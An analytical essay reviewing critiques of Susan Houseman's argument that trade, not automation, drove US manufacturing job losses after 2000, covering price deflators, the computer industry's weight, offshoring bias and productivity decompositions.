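# Criticisms of Susan Houseman's argument that trade, not automation, cost US factory jobs, and the replies to them

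## What Houseman argues and which statistics she relies on

Between 2000 and 2016 American manufacturing lost nearly 5 million jobs, over 28 percent of its workforce. Many economists blame automation, meaning equipment that takes over production tasks workers used to do. Others blame trade, above all the surge in imports from China. Susan Houseman, an economist at the W.E. Upjohn Institute for Employment Research in Michigan, blames trade. Since 2010 she has argued that the economists who blame automation misread the government's output statistics. She makes her case most fully in *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment*, a working paper that the institute issued in January 2018 and revised that June.

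### Employment share and employment level

Manufacturing's share of all jobs has been falling since the 1950s. Houseman puts it at 35 percent of private-sector jobs in 1953 and just under 10 percent in 2016. The number of factory jobs did not peak until 1979, when it was over 19 million. Manufacturing lost 1.4 million jobs in the 1980s, chiefly in primary metals, textiles and apparel. The official count fell by roughly another 700,000 over the 1990s, but manufacturers also took on an estimated one million more workers from temporary help agencies. Statisticians count those workers in services, although they work alongside the manufacturer's own employees. If they had counted them in manufacturing, employment there would have risen slightly over the decade.

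The number of factory jobs then fell by 3.4 million, or 20 percent, between 2000 and 2007, both peaks of the business cycle. Factory employment usually falls in a recession and comes back in the recovery, but this time it did not come back. Manufacturing lost a further 1.5 million jobs, net, from the start of the Great Recession to 2016. Every manufacturing industry lost jobs, and the number of manufacturing establishments fell by more than 78,000 between 2000 and 2014.

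Manufacturing's share of employment can fall while the number of factory jobs stays the same, because other sectors are adding jobs. So an explanation of the share's long decline may be correct without explaining why millions of factory jobs disappeared after 2000.

### The reading she opposed

After adjustment for inflation, manufacturing output grew about as fast as the economy for decades, even as the sector's share of jobs shrank. Labour productivity is real output per worker or per hour, so employment growth equals output growth minus productivity growth. Houseman writes the comparison between manufacturing and the whole private sector as an identity, which in words is:

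employment growth gap = output growth gap − productivity growth gap

Each gap is the private-sector growth rate minus the manufacturing growth rate. If output grows equally fast in both, the output gap is zero, and faster productivity growth in manufacturing arithmetically accounts for the entire gap in employment growth. Many commentators then equated productivity growth with automation, without noting that this was a further step.

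*Measuring Manufacturing* (Houseman, Bartik and Sturgeon, 2015) quotes the economists Robert Lawrence and Lawrence Edwards, who wrote in 2013 that concerns about American manufacturing were "not about output or growth but relate to employment". It also quotes David Chavern of the US Chamber of Commerce, who said the jobs were going "mostly to a country called 'productivity'". After the 2016 election, Mark Muro argued in *It won't be easy to bring back millions of manufacturing jobs* (Brookings, 2016) that real factory output was higher than ever, and that more manufacturing would bring few jobs because robots were increasingly doing the work. He calculated that $1 million of output had taken 25 jobs in 1980 and now took five.

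Productivity growth does not destroy jobs by itself. It lowers prices, which attracts buyers, and factories may need as many workers as before to meet the extra demand. The automation explanation therefore requires that demand for manufactured goods be limited, as demand for food is, and its defenders often compare factories with farms. In *Trading in Trump's lies* (The Jordan Times, 2017), a column that followed a longer essay for Vox, the Berkeley economist Brad DeLong named productivity growth and limited demand as the "primary culprits". DeLong estimated that they reduced manufacturing's share of non-farm jobs from 30 percent in the 1960s to 12 percent a generation later, that misguided macroeconomic policy then reduced it to 9 percent, and that China's rise reduced it only slightly further, to 8.7 percent.

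All of those numbers are shares. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, replied to DeLong in *Brad DeLong is far too lenient on trade policy's role* (EPI, 2017), a year before Houseman's paper. Bivens called the falling share "a separate question" from the loss of jobs. The number of factory jobs had stayed between 17.5 and 19.5 million from 1965 to 2000, and Bivens argued that factories were automating faster in those years than they have since.

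### How statisticians measure factory output

Everyone in the dispute starts from the same official data. The basic measure is value added, which is an industry's sales minus the materials, parts and services it buys, and is also the industry's contribution to GDP. To compare one year with another, statisticians divide the dollar figures by a price index, called the deflator, to get real output.

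Deflators are harder to calculate when the product changes. If this year's computer costs more than last year's but is also faster, part of the higher price is inflation and part is payment for a better machine. Statistical agencies try to separate the two and count the improvement as additional output, which is called quality adjustment. In Houseman's example, buyers will pay 15 percent more for a new model with more speed and memory, so 100 of the new computers count as 115 of the old.

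Suppose a factory sold 100 computers last year at $1,000 each and sells 100 better ones this year at $1,150. Sales rise from $100,000 to $115,000. The agency treats the extra $150 per computer as payment for quality, so it records no inflation and reports 15 percent more real output. If competition instead keeps the new model at $1,000, sales stay the same, but each buyer gets 15 percent more computer for the money. The deflator therefore falls by about 13 percent, and real output again rises by 15 percent. In both cases, the factory builds the same number of computers as last year.

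Making more powerful computers does not necessarily take fewer workers. If the same workforce makes the same 100 computers, but the statistics count each one as 15 percent more output because it is more powerful, measured labour productivity rises by 15 percent. Houseman told the fedgazette (2012), a publication of the Minneapolis Federal Reserve, that a current computer might count as 13 computers of 1998, and that this did not by itself mean it took fewer workers to make. Her reasoning would fail if people bought fewer computers because each was more powerful, but she said that "if anything" they buy more.

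Agencies also adjust for quality in other industries, such as cars, but Houseman finds that these adjustments have generally had a small effect on the aggregate figures compared with those for computers and semiconductors. In the 2015 chapter, Houseman and colleagues report that from 1997 to 2011 the official producer price index fell by 52 percent a year for microprocessors, 36 percent for portable computers and 28 percent for desktops.

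Those falling indexes help explain why two official measures of manufacturing diverged. Manufacturing's share of private-sector GDP in current dollars fell from 33 percent in 1953 to 13 percent in 2016, much as its share of jobs did, but its real output grew nearly as fast as the private sector's until the Great Recession. This could happen only if factory prices rose more slowly than other prices. Most of that difference in price growth disappeared when Houseman excluded the computer industry.

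### Manufacturing without the computer industry

The "computer industry" here is the official category of computer and electronic products, which includes semiconductors and telecommunications equipment. Houseman noticed the industry's influence while studying offshoring bias with three Federal Reserve economists, Christopher Kurz, Paul Lengermann and Benjamin Mandel. Offshoring bias is the error that arises when price indexes miss the saving from switching to a cheaper foreign supplier. The four reported in *Offshoring and the State of American Manufacturing* (2010) that, from 1997 to 2007, value added in manufacturing without computers grew less than a third as fast as published value added for the whole sector. The *Journal of Economic Perspectives* ran the work in 2011 as *Offshoring Bias in U.S. Manufacturing*. Houseman told Quartz in 2018 that the size of the industry's contribution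 had been "staggering"; according to Quartz, hardly anyone noticed at the time.

Martin Baily and Barry Bosworth, in *US Manufacturing* (2014), also found that manufacturing outside the computer industry, about 90 percent of the sector, had lost a substantial part of its share of real GDP and had fairly slow productivity growth. Houseman, with Timothy Bartik of the Upjohn Institute and Timothy Sturgeon of MIT, added a detailed account of why the computer industry's numbers looked as they did and why they were a poor guide to jobs.

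A small industry can raise manufacturing's growth rate substantially if it grows fast enough, because the sector's rate is roughly an average of its industries' growth rates, weighted by their shares of value added in dollars. In the 2015 chapter's figures for 1997 to 2007, the computer industry had a weight of only 10 to 13 percent, but its real value added grew by 22 percent a year. Multiplying the two gives about 2.5 percentage points of manufacturing's 3.6 percent annual growth. The remaining industries together grew by 1.2 percent a year, while the whole economy grew by 2.9 percent.

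The 2018 paper extends the comparison back to 1947. Houseman says the computer industry accounts for about 13 percent of manufacturing value added, and she removes it from both manufacturing and the private-sector total. The table gives manufacturing's average real growth as a percentage of the private sector's.

| Period | With the computer industry | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 99 | 94 |
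| 1979–2000 | 97 | 45 |
| 2000–2016 | 63 | 12 |

The computer industry made little difference to manufacturing growth until 1979, but since then it has accounted for most of the sector's apparent strength. The 12 percent in the last row amounts to growth of about 0.2 percent a year, and in 2016 manufacturers outside the computer industry produced over 6 percent less than in 2007. Their real output rose by 45 percent from 1977 to 2016, while the computer industry's rose by 19,257 percent.

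Houseman and colleagues cite market research that put the US share of the world's personal computer assembly at about 12 percent in 2001 and about 5 percent in 2012. Employment in the industry had fallen by 39 percent since 1997, compared with 30 percent in manufacturing as a whole. Because chip and computer production had been automated for decades, they attribute the industry's measured productivity growth largely to better products, and its job losses to production moving to Asia.

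The years from 2000 to 2007, when most of the job losses occurred, fit the picture of weak output less well. Manufacturing output excluding computers grew by about 1.4 percent a year, the same rate as in 1979–2000. Houseman notes that most industries slowed down and that large gains in transportation equipment and chemicals made up for them. Since overall growth did not slow while employment collapsed, measured output per worker must have grown faster than before, even outside the computer industry.

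Houseman answers that labour productivity can rise for reasons other than automation. She takes an example from a study of furniture makers by the economist Thomas Holmes. American upholstery firms sent the labour-intensive cutting and sewing of fabric to China, imported the covers in kits, and filled them with American frames and foam. Moving such work abroad raises output per worker in the remaining American plants, even if they install no new machines. In that case, the productivity growth in the statistics would come from trade.

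### Two separate claims

Houseman's paper makes one claim about statistics and another about causes, and critics often answer only one of them.

Houseman argues that the official figures offer no prima facie evidence that automation caused the decline in factory jobs. Without the computer industry, she finds, manufacturing's labour productivity has generally grown no faster, or only somewhat faster, than the private sector's, and over 1977–2016 slower output growth accounts for more of the employment gap than productivity does. These findings remove an argument for blaming automation, but they do not show that automation was harmless or that trade was responsible. Output may grow slowly because domestic demand is weak, because imports are taking the market or because exports are poor. Houseman acknowledges this, and holds that accounting identities cannot establish causes in any case. Her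 figures do mean that an explanation of the job losses must account for slow output growth. Bernstein and Posthumus later took a related view in *What We Can Learn from the Long History of Manufacturing Employment* (2025), attributing the losses largely to a decline in domestic output.

For the causal claim, Houseman relies on other economists' research, such as a study that linked a quarter of the fall in manufacturing employment from 1990 to 2007 to Chinese imports. She concludes that trade and globalization were "the major factor behind the large and swift decline" of the 2000s. This claim does not cover most of the long decline in manufacturing's share of employment, because she knew of no rigorous research on why the share fell in periods when the number of manufacturing jobs was stable or rising. She also concedes that no study captures every effect of globalization and that research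 cannot simply divide the lost jobs between trade and technology, so her conclusion about the 2000s is a judgement based on partial estimates.

Houseman's statistical claim could be wrong even if her causal claim is right, and vice versa. Showing that computers belong in the manufacturing total would weaken the statistical claim without affecting the studies of imports. If China's effect on factory jobs turned out to be smaller than estimated, the causal claim would be weaker, but the productivity figures still wouldn't be evidence of automation.

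Popular accounts have made Houseman's position sound stronger than it is. Quartz wrote that foreign competition, "not automation", was behind the losses. Houseman writes that factories continue to automate and that automation "may well have contributed" to job losses in cars and other industries, but she denies that there is evidence it sped up in the 2000s. She also accepts that statistical agencies are right in principle to count a better computer as more output, though the size of the adjustment can depend heavily on the method. She objects to treating the total for manufacturing as a description of the typical factory. In 2015 she, Bartik and Sturgeon made the modest proposal that the agencies also publish output and productivity figures for manufacturing without the computer industry.

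## Are computers rightly excluded, and are the price indexes right?

Houseman's statistical claim depends on leaving the computer industry out of the manufacturing total. Colin Grabow of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected in 2024 that this has no "limiting principle". He was replying to Helen Andrews of *The American Conservative*, who had cited Houseman. If analysts may drop an industry that did unusually well, he asked, why not drop industries that did badly for reasons unrelated to trade? Dropping tobacco and paper, for example, would make manufacturing look healthier. Smoking rates among American adults nearly halved between 1997 and 2018, and real value added in tobacco products fell by nearly 73 percent. Americans also used less paper, and real value added in that industry fell by 36 percent.

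Houseman had already given a reason for excluding computers in 2018, and it limits which other industries can be excluded. She leaves computers out because their measured growth came from better products, which need not take fewer workers to make, rather than because the industry grew fast. The adjustment for quality is very large. IndustryWeek's *No, American Manufacturing Isn't Really Booming* put the growth in the industry's value added since 1997 at 45 percent in current dollars and 699 percent after the price adjustment. Tobacco is different because when people smoke less, cigarette factories make fewer cigarettes and need fewer workers, so the fall in output helps explain the fall in jobs.

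Grabow's examples show that manufacturing output without computers doesn't measure the harm done by trade, because some of the weakness came from people giving up cigarettes and newspapers. Houseman allows for this, but people who cite her figures as proof of the damage from imports go too far.

Grabow also caught an error by Andrews, who had written that American factories were "making less stuff". He pointed to a 2016 interview in which Houseman said that output without computers was about 8 percent higher than in 1997. (Andrews would have been right about the years after 2007.) Over roughly the same period, manufacturing employment fell from about 17 million to 12 million. Together those numbers imply that output per worker rose by about half, and quality adjustment in the computer industry cannot explain that rise. This is a better argument against Houseman than the tobacco one, although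 it does not show that machines caused the increase.

Houseman's reason for excluding computers also applies to other products that improve. She reports that the number of vehicles built in the United States fell by nearly 5 percent a year from 2000 to 2007, while the motor vehicle industry's real value added grew by about 3.5 percent a year. She attributes the divergence to quality adjustment, offshoring and restructuring, but doesn't say how much each contributed. By her own reasoning, car output is also a doubtful guide to jobs. She keeps cars in because quality adjustment outside the computer industry has had little effect on the totals, so the case for excluding computers is a matter of degree. Applying her principle to cars would not help Grabow, however, because transportation equipment was one of the industries supporting output growth in those years, and removing some of its gains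 would make manufacturing outside computers look weaker.

### Consumer prices and producer prices

Both sides so far take the official deflators as given, though Houseman was wary of them. She told the Minneapolis Fed in 2012 that the quality adjustments could contain many errors, and that their size and even their direction were hard to know. Her 2018 paper includes an example of how fragile the numbers can be. The semiconductor deflator began to fall more slowly partly because Intel changed how it priced its older chips.

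In *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?*, Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2026) argue that the errors mostly cause the statistics to understate how much factories have been producing. The four economists, from the Philadelphia Federal Reserve and the University of Chicago, study total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that growth in measured inputs, such as labour and capital, does not explain. Manufacturing TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year from 1987 to 2009 and then fell very slightly through 2023. On the official figures, nearly all of the growth came from the computer industry. So far this agrees with Houseman, whose 2018 paper they cite on the point.

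Atalay and colleagues then ask whether the deflators are right. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collects two sets of domestic prices. Statisticians use its producer price index to deflate the output of almost every manufacturing industry, and its consumer price index to deflate household spending on manufactured goods. The BLS prefers to adjust for quality in fast-changing products with a hedonic regression, which estimates the value of each product feature. It makes hedonic adjustments to 36 of the 273 basic items in the consumer index but to only three narrow categories in the producer index, two of which it added in 2016 and 2018. Atalay and colleagues suspect that the consumer index gets more of the agency's limited budget because tax brackets and Social Security benefits depend on it.

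For each category of household spending, they build a price index from producer and import prices to compare with the consumer index. They average the growth in each good's domestic producer prices and import prices, weighted by how much of the good comes from each source, and then weight the goods by their shares of the category. If the resulting index shows more inflation than the consumer index, they take the difference as a sign that the producer and import indexes have missed some improvement in quality.

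From 1997 to 2023 the gap averaged 2.6 percentage points a year for durable goods and 1.1 points for nondurables. It was largest in consumer electronics. According to the NBER's *Product Quality Improvement and US Manufacturing Productivity* (2025), a summary of an earlier version of the paper, television prices fell 15.4 percent a year on the consumer index and 3.0 percent on the producer-facing indexes.

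Suppose a television factory sells $100 million worth of sets every year and never changes its workforce. If prices fall by 3.0 percent a year, the same $100 million buys about 3 percent more television each year, and statisticians record 3 percent growth in real output. If prices fall by 15.4 percent, they record about 18 percent. After ten years, output has risen by 36 percent by the first deflator and more than fivefold by the second. Measured output per worker has risen by the same amounts, although the factory employs exactly as many people as it did at the start. (The 2026 revision puts the fall on the producer side at only 1.7 percent a year, which makes the gap wider. Part of it arises because the producer figure also includes audio and other video equipment, but consumer prices for those goods fell quickly as well.)

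### From prices to productivity

The 2.6-point gap for durable goods does not mean that TFP growth in those industries is 2.6 points too low. Manufacturers also buy durable goods, such as chips, motors and machine tools. If the official indexes understate improvements in those inputs, factories have been using more real input than the statistics show, and that part of the error makes TFP growth look too high. Atalay and colleagues handle both errors with an accounting relationship between prices and productivity:

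TFP growth = growth in input prices, weighted by each input's share of costs − growth in the output price

An industry whose selling price falls relative to the prices of its inputs must be producing more from the same inputs. The correction to TFP growth is therefore the missed fall in the output price minus the missed fall in input prices, again weighted by cost. If the deflator for phones misses 6 points of price decline a year, and parts whose deflator has the same error make up half the cost of a phone, then measured TFP growth in phone manufacturing is 3 points a year too low.

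The cost shares come from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. The economists use a similar table for investment goods to correct the prices of machinery and other capital, but they don't correct wages.

By this estimate, official TFP growth from 1997 to 2023 was too low by about 1.4 points a year in durable goods, 0.3 in nondurables and 0.65 in manufacturing as a whole. The error is largest in the computer industry, at 5.5 points, and within that industry it is larger for communications, audio and video equipment than for computers themselves. Outside manufacturing, official TFP growth was about a quarter of a point too high, because those industries buy equipment whose improvement is undercounted but have little uncounted improvement in their own output to offset it. In the corrected figures, manufacturing TFP growth slowed sharply, from 2.0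 percent a year between 1997 and 2009 to 0.5 percent between 2009 and 2023.

The estimates have changed since the first draft of July 2025, which gave 1.7 points for durables and 0.4 for nondurables. That draft assumed import price indexes were as inaccurate as domestic ones and made no correction for capital goods. The 2026 version assumes the error in import prices is 1.5 times the error in domestic prices. If it is 2.5 times instead, the estimate for all manufacturing falls from 0.65 to 0.44 points.

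A more basic worry is that the consumer index may be the wrong measure. Consumer and producer indexes combine individual prices with different formulas, which by existing estimates accounts for a few tenths of a point of the gap. That is a small share of the 2.6-point gap for durables but a larger one of the 1.1-point gap for nondurables. Prices may also have fallen faster for consumer products than for the business products that the same industries make, for instance faster for iPhones than for network equipment, but the results held when the economists limited the sample to industries that sell mostly to households. Falling retail markups do not explain the gap either, because retailers' margins rose slightly.

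Atalay and colleagues call the method indirect and concede that the producer indexes could be right and the consumer indexes could overstate improvements in quality. They think this unlikely, partly because of work by David Byrne of the Federal Reserve Board and several coauthors, who examined the products themselves. Byrne and his coauthors found that official producer price indexes fell too slowly for communications equipment, data storage and semiconductors, and the BLS changed its method for semiconductors partly in response. Their findings are good evidence of the direction of the error in electronics. For furniture or food, the case depends much more on comparing the indexes.

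The paper is about productivity and does not test what caused the job losses. It finds missed quality gains across manufacturing, so output outside the computer industry probably grew faster than the near-zero rate Houseman reports for 2000–2016. That weakens her argument, but the added output consists of better products, so her reason for distrusting the computer figures as a guide to jobs applies fully to it too. A correction that raises measured productivity without changing factory work is not evidence of automation. In the computer industry, production jobs made up only about a quarter of employment in 2023, and much of the American industry now engineers and designs goods that are assembled overseas.

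Brad DeLong, who plays down the role of trade, welcomed the findings in December 2025. In *How Has U.S. Manufacturing Been Going Over the Past Generation?*, he concluded that claims of absolute stagnation look like mismeasurement. He thinks the slowdown is real but came after the financial crisis and from a higher level. He wants statisticians to measure what users value "rather than the numbers of boxes that leave the factory". This is surely right for living standards, but the number of boxes matters a good deal for employment, because somebody has to make each one. DeLong was also puzzled that the corrections widen the gap between computers and the rest of manufacturing. A wider gap makes the manufacturing total less representative of a typical factory, which was Houseman's original complaint.

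### Savings from foreign suppliers

Houseman's own work on offshoring bias points to an error in the opposite direction. Suppose a manufacturer buys a part from an American supplier for $10, then switches to a Chinese supplier who charges $6. The price indexes track each supplier's price separately, and neither price has changed, so the indexes record no fall. But the manufacturer now spends 40 percent less on the part, so statisticians conclude that it is using 40 percent fewer parts. It appears to make the same product from less material, which raises its measured productivity and real value added. Houseman and colleagues compare this with an old problem in the consumer price index, which misses the saving when shoppers switch to Wal-Mart.

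The size of the error depends on how much buying shifted to cheaper suppliers and how much cheaper they were. Imports rose from under 17 percent of manufacturers' material inputs in 1997 to 25 percent in 2007. According to industry case studies and the business press, the typical discount was 30 to 50 percent for suppliers in developing countries such as China, and 20 to 30 percent for auto parts from countries such as Mexico. Shifting 8 percent of purchases to suppliers who charge 40 percent less saves about 3 percent on materials, or 0.3 percent a year over the decade. The effect on productivity is smaller because materials are only one of a manufacturer's costs. Houseman and colleagues estimate that official figures overstated manufacturing TFP growth by 0.1 to 0.2 points a year and growth in real value added by 0.2 to 0.5 points.

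If both estimates are roughly right, the missed quality gains are several times larger than offshoring bias, and official TFP growth is too low on balance. Offshoring bias still matters for the dispute over jobs because real value added outside the computer industry was growing slowly, and Houseman and colleagues calculate that the bias may account for a fifth to a half of that growth. That portion would reflect factories buying parts abroad rather than producing more with less.

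### Output after 2000 with better deflators

Robert Gordon and Kenneth Ryu of Northwestern University try to deal with both problems in *Does the Import Invasion Explain the Disappearance of Productivity Growth in U.S. Manufacturing?* (2026). They avoid offshoring bias by dividing gross output, which is an industry's whole output before subtracting what it bought in, by hours worked. They correct the deflators with the Atalay estimates for 18 of the 19 manufacturing industries. For the computer industry they use Byrne's research, which lowers growth in the official deflator by 6.9 points a year for 1987–2010 and by 5.4 points for 2010–2023. Some of this is extrapolation, because Byrne's estimates stop in 2014 and the Atalay corrections start in 1998. Gordon and Ryu extend an average of the early Atalay corrections back to 1988.

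The corrections raise labour productivity growth after 2010 from −0.3 to 0.7 percent a year, but they also enlarge the slowdown after 2010 from 3.6 to 4.1 percentage points, because they add more to growth in the earlier years. Robert Lawrence also regards the slowdown as real. Gordon and Ryu are more interested in output a decade earlier. The table gives their corrected figures, in percent a year.

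| | 1987–2000 | 2000–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Output without computers | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Hours worked | 0.0 | −4.0 |
| Output per hour | 4.7 | 5.0 |

Even with a generous allowance for missed quality, then, output outside the computer industry stopped growing after 2000. This supports Houseman's picture of weak output more strongly than her own series does, since growth in her series held steady until 2007. The comparison is not quite fair, because 2007 was a business-cycle peak and by 2010 manufacturing had barely begun to recover from the Great Recession. Gordon and Ryu's rate for all of 2000–2023 is 0.7 percent a year, which implies about 1.2 percent after 2010. The 0.1 percent therefore reflects a deep recession as well as a longer stagnation, though 0.7 percent is still far below 3.0.

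Gordon and Ryu attribute the stagnation to an "import invasion". Across the 18 industries outside computers, they find a correlation of −0.69 between output growth in 2000–2010 and the rise in import penetration between 1989 and 2005, so output did worse where import penetration had risen more. Import penetration is imports as a share of imports plus domestic production. Output fell by 71 percent in apparel, 50 percent in textiles and 38 percent in furniture. With 18 observations and no controls, the correlation cannot show how much of the stagnation imports caused. It also arises partly from how import penetration is calculated. Because domestic production is in the denominator, a fall in an industry's output between 2000 and 2005, whatever the cause, would raise its import penetration.

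Gordon and Ryu also argue that imports squeezed profits, investment and research, which eventually slowed productivity growth too. Imports explain only part of that later slowdown. The slowdown was larger in petroleum, where import penetration was 5 percent in 2018, than in apparel, where it was 97 percent. Gordon and Ryu add other causes, including diminishing returns to research, regulation and a shortage of skilled workers. They give robots a small role, since robots made up only 1.1 percent of manufacturers' spending on equipment in 2021. Still, they say their findings support people who doubt that broad tariffs can revive American manufacturing.

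The last row of the table shows that output per hour grew slightly faster in the decade when the jobs disappeared than it had before, which counts against blaming imports alone. Gordon and Ryu reply that imports forced the least productive plants to close, which raised average productivity, so the gain "may have been partly or largely due to plant closings". They cite plant- and firm-level studies from the United States, Europe and Canada that found such an effect. But their own data are industry totals, and they acknowledge that they cannot measure how far production shifted from weaker to stronger plants within each industry.

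## Does productivity growth still account for the job losses?

In symbols, with *e* for growth in employment, *y* for growth in real output, *q* for growth in labour productivity, *p* for the private sector and *m* for manufacturing, the identity behind the case for automation is:

eₚ − eₘ = (yₚ − yₘ) − (qₚ − qₘ)

Suppose private-sector output grows by 3 percent a year and productivity by 1.5 percent, so employment grows by about 1.5 percent. In manufacturing, output grows by 2 percent and productivity by 3.5 percent, so employment falls by about 1.5 percent. Slower output growth accounts for 1 point of the 3-point gap in employment growth, and faster productivity growth accounts for the other 2. This split, called a decomposition, always adds up, regardless of why manufacturing output grew more slowly or productivity grew faster.

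### The Ball State estimate

The best-known decomposition of the job losses comes from *The Myth and the Reality of Manufacturing in America* (2015), by the Ball State University economists Michael Hicks and Srikant Devaraj. They study manufacturing without comparing it to the private sector, and split changes in output into domestic demand, imports and exports. They attribute 87.8 percent of the 5.6 million manufacturing jobs lost between 2000 and 2010 to productivity and 13.4 percent to trade, with growth in domestic demand offsetting 1.2 percent.

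They separately calculate how many workers factories would have needed to make 2010's output at 2000's productivity. Their table gives 20.3 million, while factories actually employed 12.1 million. They label the difference of about 8.2 million as jobs "not filled due to productivity". The computer industry accounts for 3.9 million of these, although it employed only 1.1 million people in 2010 and had lost fewer than 700,000 jobs over the decade.

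Houseman replied to Hicks and Devaraj in 2018 and called the computer figure, more than five times the number of jobs lost, "absurd". Most of the workers in that figure are there only because the statistics count better computers as more computers. Hicks and Devaraj had warned readers to treat the calculation as an illustration, since without productivity growth goods would have cost more and people would have bought fewer. But that caveat is about demand and doesn't address her objection about quality.

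Houseman's objection about computers does less to weaken Hicks and Devaraj's estimate that productivity growth caused 88 percent of the job losses. They attribute 90 percent of the losses in nondurable goods to productivity, and that group doesn't include computers. Averaging their figures for every industry except computers, weighted by jobs lost, gives about 89 percent.

A worse problem is that their two calculations don't agree. In textiles, output per worker rose by 22 percent, and making 2010's output at 2000's productivity would have taken 57,000 more workers than the industry had in 2010. The industry lost 345,000 jobs, so most of the loss accompanied a fall in output. Yet they attribute 97.6 percent of the loss to productivity and don't explain the difference.

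They had read some of Houseman's earlier work and tried to allow for offshoring bias by subtracting changes in purchased materials from productivity growth. They called the adjustment imperfect, and in most industries it made little difference. They made no similar adjustment for improvements in product quality.

Hicks answered Houseman once, in written remarks that Larry Mishel, former president of the Economic Policy Institute, read out when Houseman presented her research there in January 2018. The Upjohn Institute's account of the event, *Understanding the Decline in Manufacturing Employment*, does not describe the content of the remarks. Hicks repeated the original position in later columns. In *Some More Truth About Manufacturing and Trade* (2024), for Ball State's Center for Business and Economic Research, Hicks wrote that work needing 100 Indiana factory workers in 2000 needed only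 68 in 2021, and that it would be "astonishing" if the data were wrong by 5 percent.

The column doesn't name Houseman or address her main objection, which is to what people infer from the data. An error above 5 percent also would not be astonishing, because the correction that Atalay and colleagues propose for manufacturing TFP, 0.65 percentage points a year, compounds to about 14 percent over 21 years. That correction, however, would raise estimated productivity growth.

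Hicks also compares factories with farms, pointing out in *Our efficiency killed factory employment* that farming fell from 25 percent of American jobs in 1930 to about 3 percent by 1980 while the country remained a net exporter of farm goods. Imports plainly did not put those farmers out of work. But American manufacturing was running a large trade deficit when its jobs disappeared, so the comparison can't rule out imports as a cause of the factory losses.

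The disagreement is partly about how much an equation can prove. In another column for the Center for Business and Economic Research, Hicks wrote that "a bit of algebra and data" could explain the job losses. Houseman holds that no accounting identity can establish a cause. Hicks himself doesn't attribute productivity growth to machines alone. He told the student newspaper, the Ball State Daily News, that part of the growth came from better-skilled workers (*The myth, reality of manufacturing, what it means for future*, 2017).

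### Houseman's own decomposition

Houseman ran the decomposition herself to show how much it depends on computers. The table gives her results, with the computer industry removed from both manufacturing and the private sector where indicated. The last column is the employment gap multiplied by productivity's share of it, which shows how much faster productivity grew in manufacturing than in the private sector.

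| Period | Employment gap without computers, points a year | Productivity's share with computers, % | Productivity's share without computers, % | Productivity gap without computers, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–2016 | 2.6 | 85.3 | 39.1 | 1.0 |
| 1979–1989 | 3.2 | 80.5 | 52.2 | 1.7 |
| 1989–2000 | 2.2 | 113.5 | 18.5 | 0.4 |
| 2000–2007 | 3.6 | 103.7 | 74.5 | 2.7 |
| 2007–2016 | 1.9 | 33.4 | −2.0 | 0.0 |

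(A share above 100 percent means that manufacturing output grew faster than private-sector output, so productivity accounts for more than the whole gap.)

Houseman emphasises that, over the full period, excluding computers cuts productivity's share of the gap from 85 to 39 percent. Baily and Bosworth had already found that productivity grew at virtually the same rate in manufacturing without computers as in the private sector from 1987 to 2011, which would mean it accounts for none of the gap. Houseman thinks later revisions to the official data explain some of the difference between their result and hers.

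The row for 2000–2007, when manufacturing lost 3.4 million jobs, is much less favourable to Houseman. Employment grew 3.6 points a year more slowly in manufacturing than in the private sector. Even after she removes computers, faster productivity growth accounts for about 2.7 of those points, or three-quarters, and slower output growth for 0.9. Houseman doesn't discuss this row separately and says only that removing computers changes the results a great deal in every period.

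Compared with the 1990s, the employment gap widened by 1.4 points a year after 2000, while the output gap narrowed from 1.8 to 0.9 points. In the accounting, faster productivity growth therefore explains all of the widening of the employment gap.

Houseman also attributes less to productivity than she would if she decomposed the job losses themselves. She compares manufacturing with the private sector, so she explains the fall in manufacturing's share of employment rather than the fall in the number of factory jobs. That number fell by just over 3 percent a year from 2000 to 2007, while manufacturing output excluding computers grew by 1.4 percent a year. Output per worker therefore rose by more than 4.5 percent a year, which in accounting terms is more than enough to explain the entire loss.

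### The critics who press the point

Kevin Drum noticed the same pattern in *Did Manufacturing Collapse In the Aughts?*, a response to Houseman in Mother Jones. He compared the 2000s with the 1990s and found that output growth excluding computers had slowed by about a third, while productivity growth had risen by about 75 percent. He attributed the slower output growth to China and the faster productivity growth to automation. From the slopes of the graphed lines, he guessed that automation deserved 60 percent of the blame and China 40 percent, and he invited better estimates.

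Drum says both of his series exclude computers, though he labels only the output series that way when he introduces it. The official figures for all of manufacturing, from the *Manufacturing Sector* table in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database, show a much smaller acceleration. Output per hour grew by 3.9 percent a year from 1990 to 2000 and by 4.4 percent a year from 2000 to 2007. Still, Houseman's decomposition also implies a sharp acceleration outside computers, so Drum is probably right about the direction. His 60/40 split is less convincing, because it assumes that all productivity growth comes from automation and all weakness in output comes from China.

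Colin Grabow of the Cato Institute draws a similar conclusion from the 8 percent rise in factory output, excluding computers, since 1997 and the much larger fall in jobs. The 8 percent figure comes from a 2016 interview with Houseman, Coalition for Prosperous America's *Don't blame the robots!*, which also contains her best reply. She said businesses throughout the economy had introduced labour-saving technology, but output in other sectors had grown enough to keep people employed. Grabow's numbers imply that output per worker grew by a little over 2 percent a year, which is not remarkable. Houseman attributes the loss of so many jobs to very weak output "combined with automation".

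This reply works well for the two decades Grabow considers, but less well for 2000–2007, when productivity outside computers grew much faster in manufacturing than elsewhere.

Grabow's steel example is harder to dismiss. Between 1980 and 2017, employment in the industry fell by 79 percent while production rose by 8 percent, so each worker produced about five times as much. He also notes that factories added workers between 2011 and 2022 while productivity fell, and takes this as evidence that productivity drives employment. But output per worker falls by definition whenever employment grows faster than output, so productivity would have fallen whatever caused the hiring.

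Other economists defend the trade explanation by pointing to the years before 2000. Campbell (2017) objects that Hicks and Devaraj start their calculation in 2000. He calculates that without the productivity growth of 1987–2000, manufacturers would have needed 60 percent more workers to make the same output in 2000. Employment did not collapse in those years even though productivity rose quickly, so he asks what changed. Campbell says Hicks and Devaraj's figures imply that manufacturing employment would have fallen by 12 percent after 2000 if productivity had stood still. He seems to have confused 12 percent of the lost jobs with 12 percent of all jobs, since their figures imply a rise of about 14 percent over the decade. That is still much slower growth than in the earlier period. With productivity held constant, employment grows exactly as fast as output, so his question amounts to asking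 why output growth slowed.

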